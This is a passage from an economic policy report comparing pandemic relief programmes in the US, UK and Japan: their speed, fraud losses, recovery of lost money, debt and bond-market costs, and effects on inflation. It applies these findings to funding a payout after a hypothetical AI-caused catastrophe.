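Bounce Back Loans were quicker to set up and easier to abuse. The scheme opened within two weeks of the Chancellor proposing it and lent £46.5 billion in 1.5 million loans. Within the scheme's £50,000 limit, a business could borrow up to a quarter of its annual turnover, but it stated its own turnover and nobody checked the figure. Tom Hayhoe, whom the government appointed to investigate pandemic fraud, sets out in HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025) how late the controls came:

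- **June 2020:** banks began checking whether a business had already taken a loan from another bank. Most of the money had already gone out.
- **July 2020:** officials introduced a warning for inactive companies, after lenders had paid out 69 percent of the money.
- **October 2020:** the responsible department began its first full assessment of the fraud risk.

Hayhoe puts fraud and error at up to £2.8 billion, about 6 percent of the money lent. Banks had flagged £1.88 billion as suspected fraud by June 2025, according to the UK government's repayment data. Both figures probably leave out some loans to businesses that exaggerated their turnover or used the money for personal spending. The full state guarantee also gave banks little reason to look for fraud.

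Speed does not fully explain these losses. Hayhoe thinks that checking earlier for multiple loans could alone have prevented hundreds of millions of pounds of fraud and error. Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation, already ran this check as a service, and the government could have had it ready before any emergency.

### Japan's payment and the programmes compared

Japan's ¥100,000 payment to each resident was as simple as the American one but took longer to reach most people, because Japan had no national list linking residents to bank accounts. Parliament passed the budget for it on 30 April 2020, and most households received the money between May and August. The head of each household had to apply to the local authority by post or online. Municipal staff checked the details by hand, and some cities stopped taking online applications because so many contained mistakes.

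| Programme | Speed | Recipients | Sum | Estimated loss to fraud or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US household payments, first round | First payments 15 days after the law | 161.9 million payments | $271 billion | About 0.5% sent to dead people; no full estimate |
| US unemployment benefit | New benefits began in April 2020, later in some states | No comparable figure | About $900 billion | 11–15%, fraud only |
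| US Paycheck Protection Program | First applications 7 days after the law | More than 11 million loans | $800 billion | 8%, potential fraud |
| UK furlough | First claims a month after the announcement | 11.7 million jobs | £69 billion | 5.1% |
| UK Bounce Back Loans | Opened within two weeks of the proposal | 1.5 million loans | £46.5 billion | Up to 6% |
| Japan's ¥100,000 payment | Most households paid within about four months of the budget | Nearly all of about 127 million residents | ¥12.8 trillion | No comparable figure |

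The last column mixes confirmed errors, statistical estimates and suspected cases, so small differences between programmes mean little, but the gap between furlough and American unemployment benefit is large enough to take seriously. Both programmes replaced lost wages, but HMRC could check furlough claims against payroll data, while American states had to accept many applicants' own statements.

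### Getting the money back

The British government estimates that it lost £10.9 billion to fraud and error across all its pandemic spending, about 3 percent of the total. It had recovered £1.8 billion by June 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026). HMRC, the tax authority, recovered £1.3 billion of that, according to evidence in the Public Accounts Committee's *Work of the COVID Counter-Fraud Commissioner* (2026). HMRC had the data and long experience of recovering money owed, and most other departments had neither.

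The true loss is probably higher. Mark Cheeseman, who heads the government's fraud authority, told the committee that officials had not measured some areas of risk. The total also leaves out about £10 billion that the government wrote off on protective equipment, mostly for goods it had ordered and then did not need. Hayhoe told the same hearing that "an awful lot" of the missing money would never come back, because evidence had degraded and some of the money had gone abroad.

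A UK law passed in December 2025 gives public authorities twelve years instead of six to bring civil claims over pandemic fraud, though it does not apply to HMRC. The government also plans to strengthen its emergency guidance and make it easier for departments to share data. These changes might make a future scheme safer, but investigators will only begin using the main new enforcement powers in autumn 2026. In 2023, the US Labor Department had still not fully carried out 16 of the 26 recommendations that GAO had given it on unemployment benefits since 2018.

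### Why proof of loss is hard to check

A low error rate means that recipients met the rules, not that money reached the people who had lost income, and loose rules are easier to meet. Under the first furlough rules, an employee who did any work was ineligible. From July 2020 staff could work part-time and still receive support, so some of what had counted as error was now allowed.

HMRC lost a larger share of its grants for self-employed people to error and fraud after it made the rules stricter. It calculated the grants from past tax returns, and in 2020–21 it lost 3.2 percent. For later grants, applicants had to reasonably believe that the pandemic would reduce their profits. The loss rose to 10.1 percent in 2021–22, mostly because of that test. Some claimants had no evidence for their belief, and HMRC could hardly prove afterwards what they would have earned without the pandemic. Many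 of the same people would have been entitled to the money without the test.

The test still had a purpose. The National Audit Office found that self-employed people's profits, including their grants, were on average £2,217 higher in 2020–21 than in the previous year, so many had received more than they lost. A government that wants to pay only for actual losses has to answer, for every claimant, the question that HMRC struggled to answer.

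The British health department had the same difficulty when it sought money from suppliers. It disputed 64 contracts for protective equipment worth £1.48 billion, and 55 were still unresolved in December 2024, more than four years after most of the orders. Hayhoe supported dropping the claims on 49 contracts worth £762 million because they had little chance of success. He told the Public Accounts Committee that the department had to show a loss to win damages. It had bought about nine years' supply of surgical gowns, so a supplier of defective gowns could argue that nobody would ever have worn them.

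### Funds that assess each claim

The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund is a successful American example of assessing individual losses after a catastrophe. Congress created it eleven days after the 2001 attacks. Its special master, the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, calculated awards from each victim's expected earnings and family circumstances, then deducted other compensation such as life insurance. By the time the first phase ended in June 2004, he had awarded just over $7 billion to the families of 2,880 people killed and to 2,680 people injured.

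The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund made 5,560 awards in 33 months, or about 170 a month. At that rate, 100,000 claims would take almost 50 years, and a fund with twenty times the capacity would still need two and a half years. The fund could have gone somewhat faster, since many families applied only in the last weeks before the December 2003 deadline. But its task was unusually simple, because there was rarely any doubt about what had killed the victims, and most had an employer who could confirm their pay. Illnesses that appeared later were harder to assess. Congress reopened the fund for them in 2011, and it still takes claims.

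The Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program had a much worse record. It compensates people in the United States who are seriously injured by vaccines, drugs or devices during a declared health emergency. Claimants normally have one year to apply and must provide strong medical evidence that the product caused the injury. By the end of 2024 they had filed more than 13,000 COVID-19 claims. Many had waited years for a decision, and the programme had paid well under 1 percent of the claims.

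Many claims were weak or late, so the share paid reflects more than administrative failure. The programme was also tiny before the pandemic and lacked the staff to process thousands of applications. Even a well-staffed office would have struggled to decide whether a vaccine had caused an illness, because people fall ill for many reasons in the weeks after a vaccination. The September 11th fund seldom had to work out what had caused a death.

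### Which AI losses a state could pay at this speed

If an AI-assisted attack shut down power and commerce across much of a country for several weeks, but banks and tax records survived, the government could replace some of the lost income as quickly as during the pandemic. Larger payments take no longer to send. The United States could deliver $1 trillion through 160 million transfers of $6,250, although many recipients would have lost far less than that and some far more.

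Within a month or two, a government with payroll records like HMRC's could also pay wages at firms that had to close. Governments without such records would probably have to pay through banks again and accept more fraud. Asking small firms for documents might prevent less fraud than it would have in 2020, because anyone with an AI system can now produce convincing false ones.

Large, well-known companies are easier to pay accurately. During the pandemic the British government gave £14 billion in direct support to the rail sector, and the transport department assigned a finance manager to each rail franchise to watch its costs. Hayhoe's report describes such support as having a low risk of fraud. A government could support electricity companies, hospitals and payment networks in the same way, at least for their running costs.

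Full compensation for deaths, injuries, destroyed property and ruined businesses would take years. Officials would have to establish the size of each loss and, if the money was only for AI victims, its cause. The cause might be comparatively easy to establish for a released pathogen if a laboratory test could identify it. But a patient who died during a power cut might have died anyway, and a company that lost its data might already have been failing. The vaccine injury programme is a closer precedent than the September 11th fund for cases where the cause is unclear.

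A government could pay every bereaved family or damaged business a fixed sum at once and assess the rest later. People would get money in the first months, though it might not match their losses. Since so little of the money wrongly paid in the pandemic was recovered, the first payment would have to be an amount the state could afford to lose.

All of this depends on electronic payments still working. In 2020 the IRS sent about 35 million paper cheques by 5 June, or roughly 4.5 million a week from the day the first payments went out. At that pace, posting all 159 million payments would have taken about eight months, though the IRS may have been able to print cheques faster.

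## Bond markets and public debt: who lent the money and what it costs now

Central banks bought so many government bonds in 2020 that the year's low interest rates are weak evidence of what private lenders alone would have accepted. Rates have since risen substantially. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan could probably each borrow on the scale of 2020 again, but at a much higher interest cost, and their central banks could help only if inflation were low enough.

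### The rush for cash in March 2020

A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at the current price. When investors sell a bond, its price falls and its yield rises. In most crises, investors buy US Treasury bonds, the debt of the federal government, because they expect to be able to resell them at any time. They did so early in the pandemic, and on 9 March 2020 the yield on ten-year Treasuries fell to about 0.5 percent.

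Over the next nine days the yield more than doubled, to about 1.2 percent, while share prices were still falling. Investors needed cash, and Treasuries were the easiest thing they owned to sell. Mutual funds had to repay customers who were withdrawing their money, and foreign central banks wanted dollars to support their own currencies. Some hedge funds had bought Treasuries with borrowed money to profit from tiny price differences between the bonds and futures contracts, and losses forced them out of the trade. Dealers, who normally buy bonds and hold them until they find another buyer, could not take on so many at once.

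The Federal Reserve promised on 15 March to buy at least $500 billion of Treasuries, and eight days later it dropped the limit. By the end of April it had added more than $1.4 trillion to its holdings, and trading was close to normal. In Britain, yields on gilts (UK government bonds) also rose sharply until the Bank of England announced £200 billion of bond purchases. In June its governor, Andrew Bailey, said the government would otherwise have struggled to fund itself in the short run.

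The selling peaked before Congress passed the CARES Act, so lenders were not objecting to the cost of the rescue. An AI catastrophe that included a cyberattack on banks or exchanges could set off the same rush for cash in the same week that the government needed to borrow. The Federal Reserve ended the 2020 panic by buying bonds electronically from dealers, which it could not do if the attack had also disabled the systems for trading and settling them.

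### Who bought the new debt

Central banks went on buying long after the panic was over:

- **United States:** from February 2020 to March 2022, the Federal Reserve's Treasury holdings rose by about $3.3 trillion. Federal debt held by the public, which includes the central bank's share, rose by about $6.5 trillion, so the Federal Reserve absorbed about half of the increase.
- **United Kingdom:** the Bank of England had bought about £440 billion of gilts by December 2021. That is roughly what the government borrowed in the two financial years from April 2020.
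- **Japan:** the Bank of Japan's holdings of government debt rose by about ¥46 trillion in fiscal 2020. The government sold about ¥109 trillion of bonds to cover that year's deficit, so the purchases equalled a little over two-fifths of the new borrowing.

The central banks bought bonds mainly from investors, not directly from governments. A pension fund, for example, might sell an old bond to the central bank and use the money to buy a new one. These purchases still left private lenders holding much less of the extra debt.

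At the end of 2020, ten-year yields were about 0.9 percent in the United States, 0.2 percent in the UK and almost zero in Japan. The American and British yields were lower than a year earlier, before the borrowing began. Lenders showed no sign of reaching a limit, but this is only modest evidence that the limit was far off, because the largest buyer in each market was the central bank, which could create the money it paid with. Households were also saving far more than usual while shops and restaurants were closed, and banks put some of the extra deposits into government bonds.

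Later American borrowing is a better test of whether the government can borrow this much without its central bank. From spring 2022 to autumn 2025, the Federal Reserve cut its Treasury holdings by about $1.6 trillion while federal debt held by the public grew by about $6.4 trillion. Other lenders took on about $8 trillion in three and a half years, far more than the $4.51 trillion that agencies had spent under the six relief laws. For most of that time the ten-year yield was between 3.5 and 5 percent. So the United States can borrow as much as it spent on pandemic relief without its central bank, though at much higher interest rates and perhaps not as quickly. Those lenders supplied about $2.3 trillion a year, while pandemic spending in the peak twelve months was about $3 trillion, on top of the deficit the government already had.

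### Why central bank purchases became expensive

When a central bank buys a bond, it pays by crediting the seller's bank with reserves, the deposits that commercial banks keep at the central bank. It pays interest on most of these reserves at or near its policy rate, the short-term rate it sets to control inflation. If we count the central bank as part of the state, the state has swapped fixed-rate debt for debt whose rate can change as soon as the policy rate does.

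When the Bank of England buys a £100 gilt that pays £1 a year for ten years, it creates £100 of reserves and pays interest on them at its policy rate. That rate was 0.1 percent for most of 2020 and 2021, so the state paid 10 pence a year on the reserves instead of £1 to an investor. By August 2023 the rate was 5.25 percent, and the same reserves cost £5.25 a year. The Bank's gilt holdings peaked at £875 billion, and at that size each extra percentage point cost nearly £9 billion a year.

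The British Treasury had agreed to cover any losses on the programme. It received about £124 billion of profits while rates were low and has been paying money back since late 2022. The Federal Reserve normally hands its profits to the US Treasury, but it lost about $114 billion in 2023, so the payments stopped. It will keep future profits until it has made up the losses. Japan's policy rate was below zero until March 2024. *Japan-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, gives a rate of 1.25 percent for December 2026. At that rate, every ¥100 trillion of reserves costs ¥1.25 trillion a year.

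Central banks can reduce this cost by paying no interest on part of the reserves, but commercial banks then bear it, much like a tax. A government that expected rates to rise could also sell more long-term bonds and fix its costs for decades, but central bank bond purchases undo that protection. The purchases can calm a market and make the first year of a payout cheap, but the state pays more as soon as inflation forces the policy rate up.

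### What a large payout adds to the debt

Economists use a short equation to follow the debt ratio from one year to the next. The ratio, the primary balance and the payout are all shares of GDP:

**new ratio = old ratio × (1 + r)/(1 + g) − primary balance + payout**

Here r is the average interest rate on the debt and g is the growth rate of GDP, both including inflation. The primary balance is revenue minus spending, excluding interest and, in this case, the payout. Interest adds to the debt, while growth reduces it relative to GDP.

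A country with debt of 100 percent of GDP, an interest rate of 4 percent, growth of 3 percent and a primary balance of zero would have a debt ratio of 100 × 1.04/1.03, or about 101 percent, after a year. A payout of 20 percent of GDP, close to what the United States and the UK each spent in the pandemic, would raise that to about 121 percent.

A payout of 20 percent of GDP, borrowed at 4 percent, adds 0.8 percent of GDP to the yearly interest bill. Because the economy is growing too, the government can stop the debt-to-GDP ratio from rising further without covering all of that interest from taxes. With the interest rate 1 point above the growth rate, it needs an extra 0.2 percent of GDP a year. In the American economy of 2026, the payout would be about $6.5 trillion and the interest about $260 billion a year. Keeping the ratio stable would take about $65 billion a year in tax increases or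 spending cuts, indefinitely. Paying off the whole sum in twenty years would take about 1.1 percent of GDP a year.

If the interest rate is below the growth rate, the debt from the payout shrinks relative to GDP, even if the government borrows to pay all the interest. With interest at 3 percent and growth at 4 percent, a debt of 20 percent of GDP would fall to 15 percent after thirty years. Rapid growth and inflation caused much of the fall in British and American debt relative to GDP after the Second World War.

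If the catastrophe also cut GDP by 5 percent that year, the old debt alone would rise from 100 to more than 109 percent of GDP. Lost tax revenue and higher benefit claims might add another 5 percent, and the payout would bring the total to nearly 135 percent.

Heavy borrowing can also raise the interest rate on the rest of the debt. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, assumes that each percentage-point rise in the ratio of debt to GDP adds about 0.02 percentage points to interest rates. A 20-point rise in the ratio would therefore add 0.4 percentage points. On debt of about 120 percent of GDP, the extra interest would be almost 0.5 percent of GDP a year once the government had refinanced everything at the new rate. The CBO's figure is an average for ordinary times, and rates can rise much faster in a panic.

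### The British gilt crisis of 2022

On 23 September 2022 the British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts, on top of energy subsidies that he expected to cost £60 billion in the first six months. He did not publish a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster. By the evening of 27 September the yield on thirty-year gilts had risen by more than a percentage point, an exceptionally large rise for a rich country's bonds.

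Much of the selling came from pension funds that needed cash for collateral, rather than from a judgement on the tax cuts. These funds owe pensions decades into the future, and many used liability-driven investment to protect themselves against falling interest rates. They borrowed against the gilts they owned to buy more. When gilt prices fell, their lenders demanded more collateral. The quickest way to raise it was to sell gilts, which lowered prices again and led to further demands.

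On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of long-dated gilts over thirteen days. The thirty-year yield fell by about a percentage point that day, and the Bank bought only £19.3 billion in the end. Its staff later estimated that forced sales by these funds accounted for at least half of the fall in gilt prices.

That leaves up to half for other causes. Yields were rising around the world that month, but the pound also fell to a record low against the dollar, which pension funds selling gilts for pounds cannot explain. Investors seem to have doubted that the government would pay for its plans. It reversed nearly all the tax cuts by 17 October, and Liz Truss announced her resignation as prime minister three days later. So gilt prices would have fallen that week even without leverage, which probably turned the fall into a crisis.

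The 2022 tax cuts came to less than 2 percent of GDP a year, and lenders had financed a far larger sum in 2020 without complaint, so the size of the borrowing can't have been the main problem. Unlike pandemic aid, the tax cuts were meant to be permanent. Inflation had also risen from a low level in 2020 to close to 10 percent, and the Bank of England, which had been buying gilts in 2020, was about to start selling them.

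A payout after an AI catastrophe would be a single, easily explained expense, and in that respect closer to the spending of 2020. It would go more smoothly if the government also published a forecast and said how it would cover the interest. But officials could not rule out another hidden weakness like the pension funds' borrowing. British regulators now make those funds hold larger reserves against a fall in gilt prices, but other investors may be forced to sell next time, as some American hedge funds were in 2020.

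### Debt and interest in 2019 and 2026

All three governments now pay more to borrow than they did before the pandemic. The American figures for 2026 are Treasury data for the fiscal year that ended in September, reported in Collection Industry News' *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day* (2026). The British debt ratio comes from LBC's *Budget 2026 forecasts* (2026), and the interest bills and gilt yields come from ABC Money's *Debt interest bill set to reach £160bn as gilt yields rise* (2026), both of which use OBR figures. Japan's debt ratio comes from Xinhua's *Japan's 10-year gov't bond yield hits highest level since Oct. 1996* (2026), and its interest bill is the amount the government budgeted.

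| Country | Measure | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal debt held by the public | 79% of GDP | 100% of GDP |
| United States | Net interest | $375 billion (1.8% of GDP) | $1.05 trillion (3.2%) |
| United States | Ten-year yield | 1.9% at year-end | Above 5% in October |
| United Kingdom | Public sector net debt | 80–85% of GDP | 93.1% of GDP (2025–26) |
| United Kingdom | Debt interest | £39 billion (1.7% of GDP, 2019–20) | £109 billion (3.5%, 2025–26) |
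| United Kingdom | Ten-year yield | 0.8% at year-end | 4.5–5.5% since March |
| Japan | Government debt | About 200% of GDP | About 200% of GDP |
| Japan | Interest, central government | ¥8.8 trillion (1.6% of GDP) | ¥13 trillion (about 1.9%) |
| Japan | Ten-year yield | About 0% at year-end | 2.77% in December |

The three debt ratios use different definitions, so they are better for comparing each country with its own past than with the others. Official American figures for the rise in net interest in fiscal 2026 also differ slightly, from 8 percent in the Treasury data to 11 percent in the CBO figures reported in *Federal budget deficit hits $2T as national debt costs surge* (Revell, 2026). Both sources put the deficit at about $2 trillion.

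Interest bills have risen more slowly than yields because governments pay today's rates only on new borrowing and on old bonds they replace. Higher rates affect the United States sooner than the other two. About a third of its publicly held debt, more than $10 trillion, matures within twelve months, partly because the Treasury has been issuing more short-term debt. Each percentage point of interest on that debt costs about $100 billion a year.

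American debt is growing more slowly relative to GDP than the deficit suggests, because GDP is growing faster than the interest rate on the debt. In fiscal 2026, the average interest rate on federal debt was 3.53 percent, while GDP grew by about 6 percent including inflation. The deficit excluding interest was about 2.9 percent of GDP. Under these conditions, debt equal to 100 percent of GDP would rise by only about half a percentage point of GDP in a year. But about 4 points of the GDP growth were inflation. With an interest rate of 5 percent and GDP growth of 4 percent, the same deficit would add almost 4 points a year.

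Forecasts of federal interest costs made early in 2026 already look too low. In February the CBO expected the ten-year Treasury yield to average 4.1 percent in 2026 and projected interest costs of $2.1 trillion in 2036. War with Iran then drove up oil prices and bond yields. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for smaller deficits, estimates that interest costs in 2036 would reach $2.8 trillion, or 5.9 percent of GDP, if yields stay about a percentage point above the CBO's path.

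The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) expects debt interest to reach £160 billion, or 4.2 percent of GDP, in 2031–32. In its October forecast, borrowing falls to around 2 percent of GDP and debt stabilises at a high level, according to Hall-Strutt's *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing* (2026). That outcome depends on growth recovering from 1 percent in 2027 to between 1.6 and 1.8 percent in later years, the rates given in LBC's *UK growth forecast slashed to 1% for next year* (2026). The interest forecast may already be slightly low, because the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) uses market prices from the ten working days to 19 August, and borrowing costs kept rising after that.

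Japan's position has changed most in the bond market. Its ten-year yield reached 2.925 percent on 17 August, a rise that The Straits Times' *Japan’s 10-year bond yield hits 3-decade high* (2026) linked to inflation and expected rate increases around the world. It passed 3 percent on 1 September, a day after media reported that ministries would request a record budget of about ¥143 trillion. It touched 3.115 percent on 25 September, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Long-Term Interest Rate Climbs to 3.115%, Highest in 30 Years*, as American yields briefly exceeded 5.2 percent. By 3 December it had fallen to 2.77 percent. Japan still pays an average of only about 1 percent on its debt because most of its bonds date from the years of near-zero rates. Its interest bill will therefore keep rising for years even if yields stay where they are.

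### Whether states could borrow as much again

At the ten-year rates of late 2020, borrowing for a payout of 20 percent of GDP would have cost the United States about 0.2 percent of GDP a year in interest, and the UK and Japan almost nothing. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the same payout would cost 1 percent of GDP a year, which for the United States is about $330 billion, or 6 percent of federal revenue. This would be painful, but it is well within what a rich country can pay.

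The United States would have the least trouble finding lenders. Investors have taken on enormous amounts of its debt since 2022, and many banks and foreign governments need to hold dollars. The difficulty would be selling enough debt in a single year to replace more than $10 trillion of maturing debt, cover a $2 trillion deficit and fund the $6.5 trillion payout. Most of the maturing debt is short-term and investors replace it routinely, but a government with that much to refinance could not delay borrowing until a market panic passed.

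The UK has less room to borrow. A payout of 20 percent of GDP would be about £620 billion, and borrowing it at 5 percent would add £31 billion a year in interest. The government's margin against its own stability rule in 2029–30 is £14.5 billion, according to Resolution Foundation figures cited by ABC Money. Parliament can suspend a fiscal rule in an emergency, but lenders would still want to know where the money was coming from. Taxes are already on course to reach 38.6 percent of GDP in 2031–32, up from 32.9 percent in 2019–20 and the highest since records began in 1948. The ageing population will also put pressure on spending. *UK debt will grow "explosively" if not addressed by governments* (Wise, 2026) reports an OBR projection that spending other than debt interest will rise from 40 percent of GDP in 2030–31 to 49 percent by 2075–76.

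Japan could probably still borrow on the 2020 scale, mainly because Japanese institutions, including the central bank, hold most of its debt and are unlikely to all sell at once. A payout of 20 percent of GDP would be almost as large as the whole budget ministries requested for fiscal 2027, and news of that budget helped push yields to a thirty-year high.

Central banks' options would depend on the kind of disaster. In 2020 inflation was low and people spent less, so central banks could buy bonds without abandoning their goal of stable prices. A catastrophe that frightened people into saving might allow the same policy. One that destroyed power stations or stopped deliveries would leave people with money and too little to buy, and central banks might have to raise interest rates while the government was borrowing.

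An attack may also raise the victim's own borrowing costs. *Pricing Catastrophe* (Ichev and Spruk, 2026) examined Israel's ten-year government bond yields after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It compared them with an estimate of what they would have been without the attack, based on data from other advanced economies. Yields rose sharply and stayed higher, both in absolute terms and relative to American yields, even though an indicator of future economic activity improved. The study suggests that investors had come to think another disaster was more likely and wanted to be paid for the risk.

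It covers one country, and Israel also fought an expensive war, so the extra yield may partly reflect the borrowing that followed. Investors kept lending to Israel, but the result still matters for an AI catastrophe that hits one country much harder than the rest. The pandemic hit every country at once, so investors had nowhere obviously safer to put their money. After an attack on the UK alone, they could buy American or German bonds instead.

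The United States could very likely repeat its 2020 response, and the UK and Japan probably could too, at a higher cost and with less room for mistakes. A second payout soon afterwards would be harder for all three. American debt rose by about 20 points of GDP in the pandemic and has stayed near that higher level, so each new emergency adds to the debt left by the last.

### Whether growth from AI could pay for it

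AI might itself improve the public finances. The most detailed estimates are in Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). They begin with the CBO's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. They then add faster growth in productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, in four scenarios:

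- **Shared gains:** AI adds 0.5 points to yearly productivity growth, and everyone's income rises in proportion. Debt in 2056 is 39 points lower than in the CBO projection, at about 136 percent of GDP.
- **Unequal gains:** productivity grows at the same rate, but the richest fifth of people receive all the extra income. They pay higher average tax rates, so debt is 49 points lower.
- **Job losses:** the unequal gains continue, and about 3 million people at any time have lost work or stopped looking for it. Other workers make up the lost output, so debt is again 49 points lower.
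- **Gains to capital:** AI adds a full point to productivity growth, but the extra income all goes to wealthy owners of capital. Debt is still only 49 points lower, because the government taxes capital income more lightly.

In the last scenario, Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of about 15 percent on the extra capital income. If workers in the richest fifth shared the gains and the rate were 25.9 percent, debt would end up 94 points lower, below today's level.

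In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points of improvement come from assuming that spending grows more slowly than GDP, 7 from the effect of higher GDP and interest rates on existing debt, and only 2 from higher tax revenue. Under current law, for example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages. The paper casts doubt on whether Congress would let this continue, because many kinds of spending have kept pace with GDP for decades. If Congress raised spending to match the larger economy, much of the gain would disappear. The 39-point estimate also assumes that faster growth pushes interest rates up. If rates did not change, debt would be another 12 points lower.

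CBO director Phillip Swagel also doubts that growth alone would control the debt, because higher wages raise Social Security costs and a strong economy tends to raise interest rates. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hopeful, saying that with growth of 3 percent "we grow our way out of this". The NBER estimates are closer to Swagel's view, because debt is a larger share of GDP in 2056 than it is now in all four main scenarios.

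The debt from a payout of 20 percent of GDP would grow to about 27 percent of GDP over thirty years if the government borrowed to pay the interest and r − g was 1 point. The gains in these scenarios are large enough to offset one such payout, but not to reduce debt as well. They also arrive slowly, and in the first three scenarios GDP is only about 5 percent higher after ten years. *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026) reports a preliminary Penn Wharton estimate that AI could reduce US deficits by $400 billion by 2035, about 6 percent of a $6.5 trillion payout. In the same article, the credit rating agency Moody's warns that governments may have to pay for power grids and support for displaced workers before the gains appear, and could lose tax revenue if wages fall.

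Dynan and colleagues were not trying to plan for a catastrophe, and they leave out AI's effects on national security. A government that relied on their growth scenarios to pay for an AI disaster could lose much of the extra growth just when it needed the money, because businesses might stop using AI after the disaster.

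## Estimates of how much inflation the spending caused

A large payout can raise prices as well as debt, and economists disagree about how much the pandemic spending raised prices. Annual consumer price inflation in the United States rose from less than 2 percent at the start of 2021 to 7.9 percent in February 2022 and about 9 percent that June, the highest in forty years. The main estimates imply that every 10 percent of GDP spent raised the price level by about 0.5 to 6.5 percent. A range of 1 to 3 percent fits the evidence best, but only for economies in roughly the condition they were in during 2020 and 2021.

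Some studies estimate the effect on the inflation rate and others the effect on the price level. If spending adds 3 percentage points to inflation for one year, prices end up 3 percent higher and stay higher after inflation returns to normal. If the extra inflation lasts two years, prices end up about 6 percent higher. Several studies use core inflation, which leaves out food and energy because their prices are volatile.

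### Comparing countries that spent more and less

The simplest approach is to check whether countries that spent more also had more inflation. *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (Jordà, Liu, Nechio and colleagues, 2022), a letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares the United States with Canada, the UK and seven countries in northern and western Europe. During 2021, core inflation rose from below 2 percent to above 4 percent in the United States, and from about 1 percent to 2.5 percent on average in the other countries. Americans' disposable income (income after taxes and benefits) had also risen much more than elsewhere, jumping after the CARES Act and again after the American Rescue Plan.

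To estimate how much of the inflation came from the extra income, the letter divides the countries into those with generous support and those with modest support. It then uses a Phillips curve, a statistical relationship between inflation and how close an economy is to full capacity. Economists usually use unemployment to measure how close an economy is to capacity, but lockdowns had made unemployment figures hard to interpret, so the letter uses the gap between disposable income and its earlier trend. It estimates that American inflation would have been about 3 percentage points lower by the end of 2021 if American support had been as modest as in the countries with modest support.

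The data cover few countries and less than two years of the pandemic. Jordà and colleagues accept that the estimate has "considerable uncertainty" and is high compared with other research. The United States also differed from Europe in ways that had little to do with government payments, such as how soon its economy reopened. However, the method measures only the effect of spending more than the modest group did, which pushes the estimate down because it leaves out any inflation caused by that group's own spending.

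*Demand-Supply imbalance during the Covid-19 pandemic* (de Soyres, Santacreu and Young, 2022), later published in the St. Louis Fed's journal, makes a larger comparison, covering 52 countries. It measures stimulus as the amount by which government spending in 2020 and 2021 exceeded its earlier trend, and inflation as the rate in the year to February 2022 minus each country's average for 2015–2019. Ending in February 2022 excluded most of the rise in energy prices that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

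Spending about 7 percent above trend was associated with roughly 1.1 points of extra inflation. For the United States this comes to 2.6 points, about a third of the 7.9 percent inflation rate reported for February 2022 (Bove 2023, *Stimulus money boosted inflation by 2.6%*). For Germany it comes to 1.1 points. American stimulus was also associated with about 2.3 points of extra inflation in Canada and 0.6 points in the UK, because Americans spent some of the money on imports and drove up prices abroad.

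De Soyres and colleagues also studied how the extra money might have raised prices. They used phone-location data to track when people in each country stayed at home and when they went out again. As movement recovered, purchases of goods grew faster in countries with more stimulus, but industrial production did not. Households had more money to spend on about the same quantity of goods.

The obvious weakness is that the countries worst hit by the pandemic may have spent more and also had more inflation for other reasons. An earlier, shorter version of the analysis, *Fiscal policy and excess inflation during Covid-19* (De Soyres, Santacreu and Young, 2022), raised this problem without solving it. The longer paper adjusts for how far production and movement fell in each country, and the estimated effect of domestic stimulus hardly changes. This is reassuring, though these are crude measures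 of how badly a country suffered. The paper describes its results as illustrative and "perhaps the higher end" of what stimulus could have done to prices. Domestic stimulus alone explains only 19 percent of the variation in extra inflation between countries.

Hale, Leer and Nechio (2023) looked at the weeks after governments announced support. NBER's summary of their research, *Pandemic-Related Stimuli and the Rise of Inflation*, reports that support worth 10 percent of GDP raised the inflation rate by 0.4 percentage points within three months. Support for consumers started to affect prices after five weeks, and the effect peaked at twelve. The full paper, *Fiscal Policy Design and Inflation*, found that the effect was twice as large when consumer confidence was improving, and larger and much faster when governments paid cash. These figures probably understate the total effect, because a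 three-month window misses money that households saved in 2020 and spent in 2021. They are more useful for showing that the same sum can have different effects depending on who receives it and when.

### Why one forecast was only 0.3 points

In October 2021, Barnichon, Oliveira and Shapiro (2021), also from the San Francisco Fed, estimated in *Is the American Rescue Plan Taking Us Back to the ’60s?* that the plan would raise inflation by only about 0.3 percentage points a year through 2022. They first estimated how much the plan would raise the number of job vacancies per unemployed person, using more than a century of data on what happened when the government suddenly spent more because of wars and other geopolitical events. They then used data from 1960 to 2021 to estimate how much inflation rises when that ratio rises.

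The first step implied that the plan would add about 0.6 vacancies per unemployed person during the year. There were already about 1.25 in August 2021, so the increase would be enough to take the ratio close to its 1968 record. The second step implied that this would raise inflation by only about 0.3 percentage points in 2021, slightly more than 0.2 points in 2022 and almost nothing in 2023.

The estimate is low partly because it covers only one law, worth about 9 percent of GDP, and leaves out the money that Congress had approved in 2020. But it is low even for one law, mainly because inflation barely responded to the job market over much of the period in the data, so a straight line fitted to those decades has a shallow slope. If employers start raising wages and prices quickly only once they run out of people to hire, that line will understate how much inflation responds when vacancies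 are near a record.

Barnichon and colleagues also assumed that people would go on expecting low inflation in the long run, as they had for twenty years. Under that assumption, a temporary rise in prices does not feed into the next round of wage demands. Their model also links spending to inflation through the job market, so it would miss much of the inflation that came from households all trying to buy cars or furniture that factories could not produce any faster.

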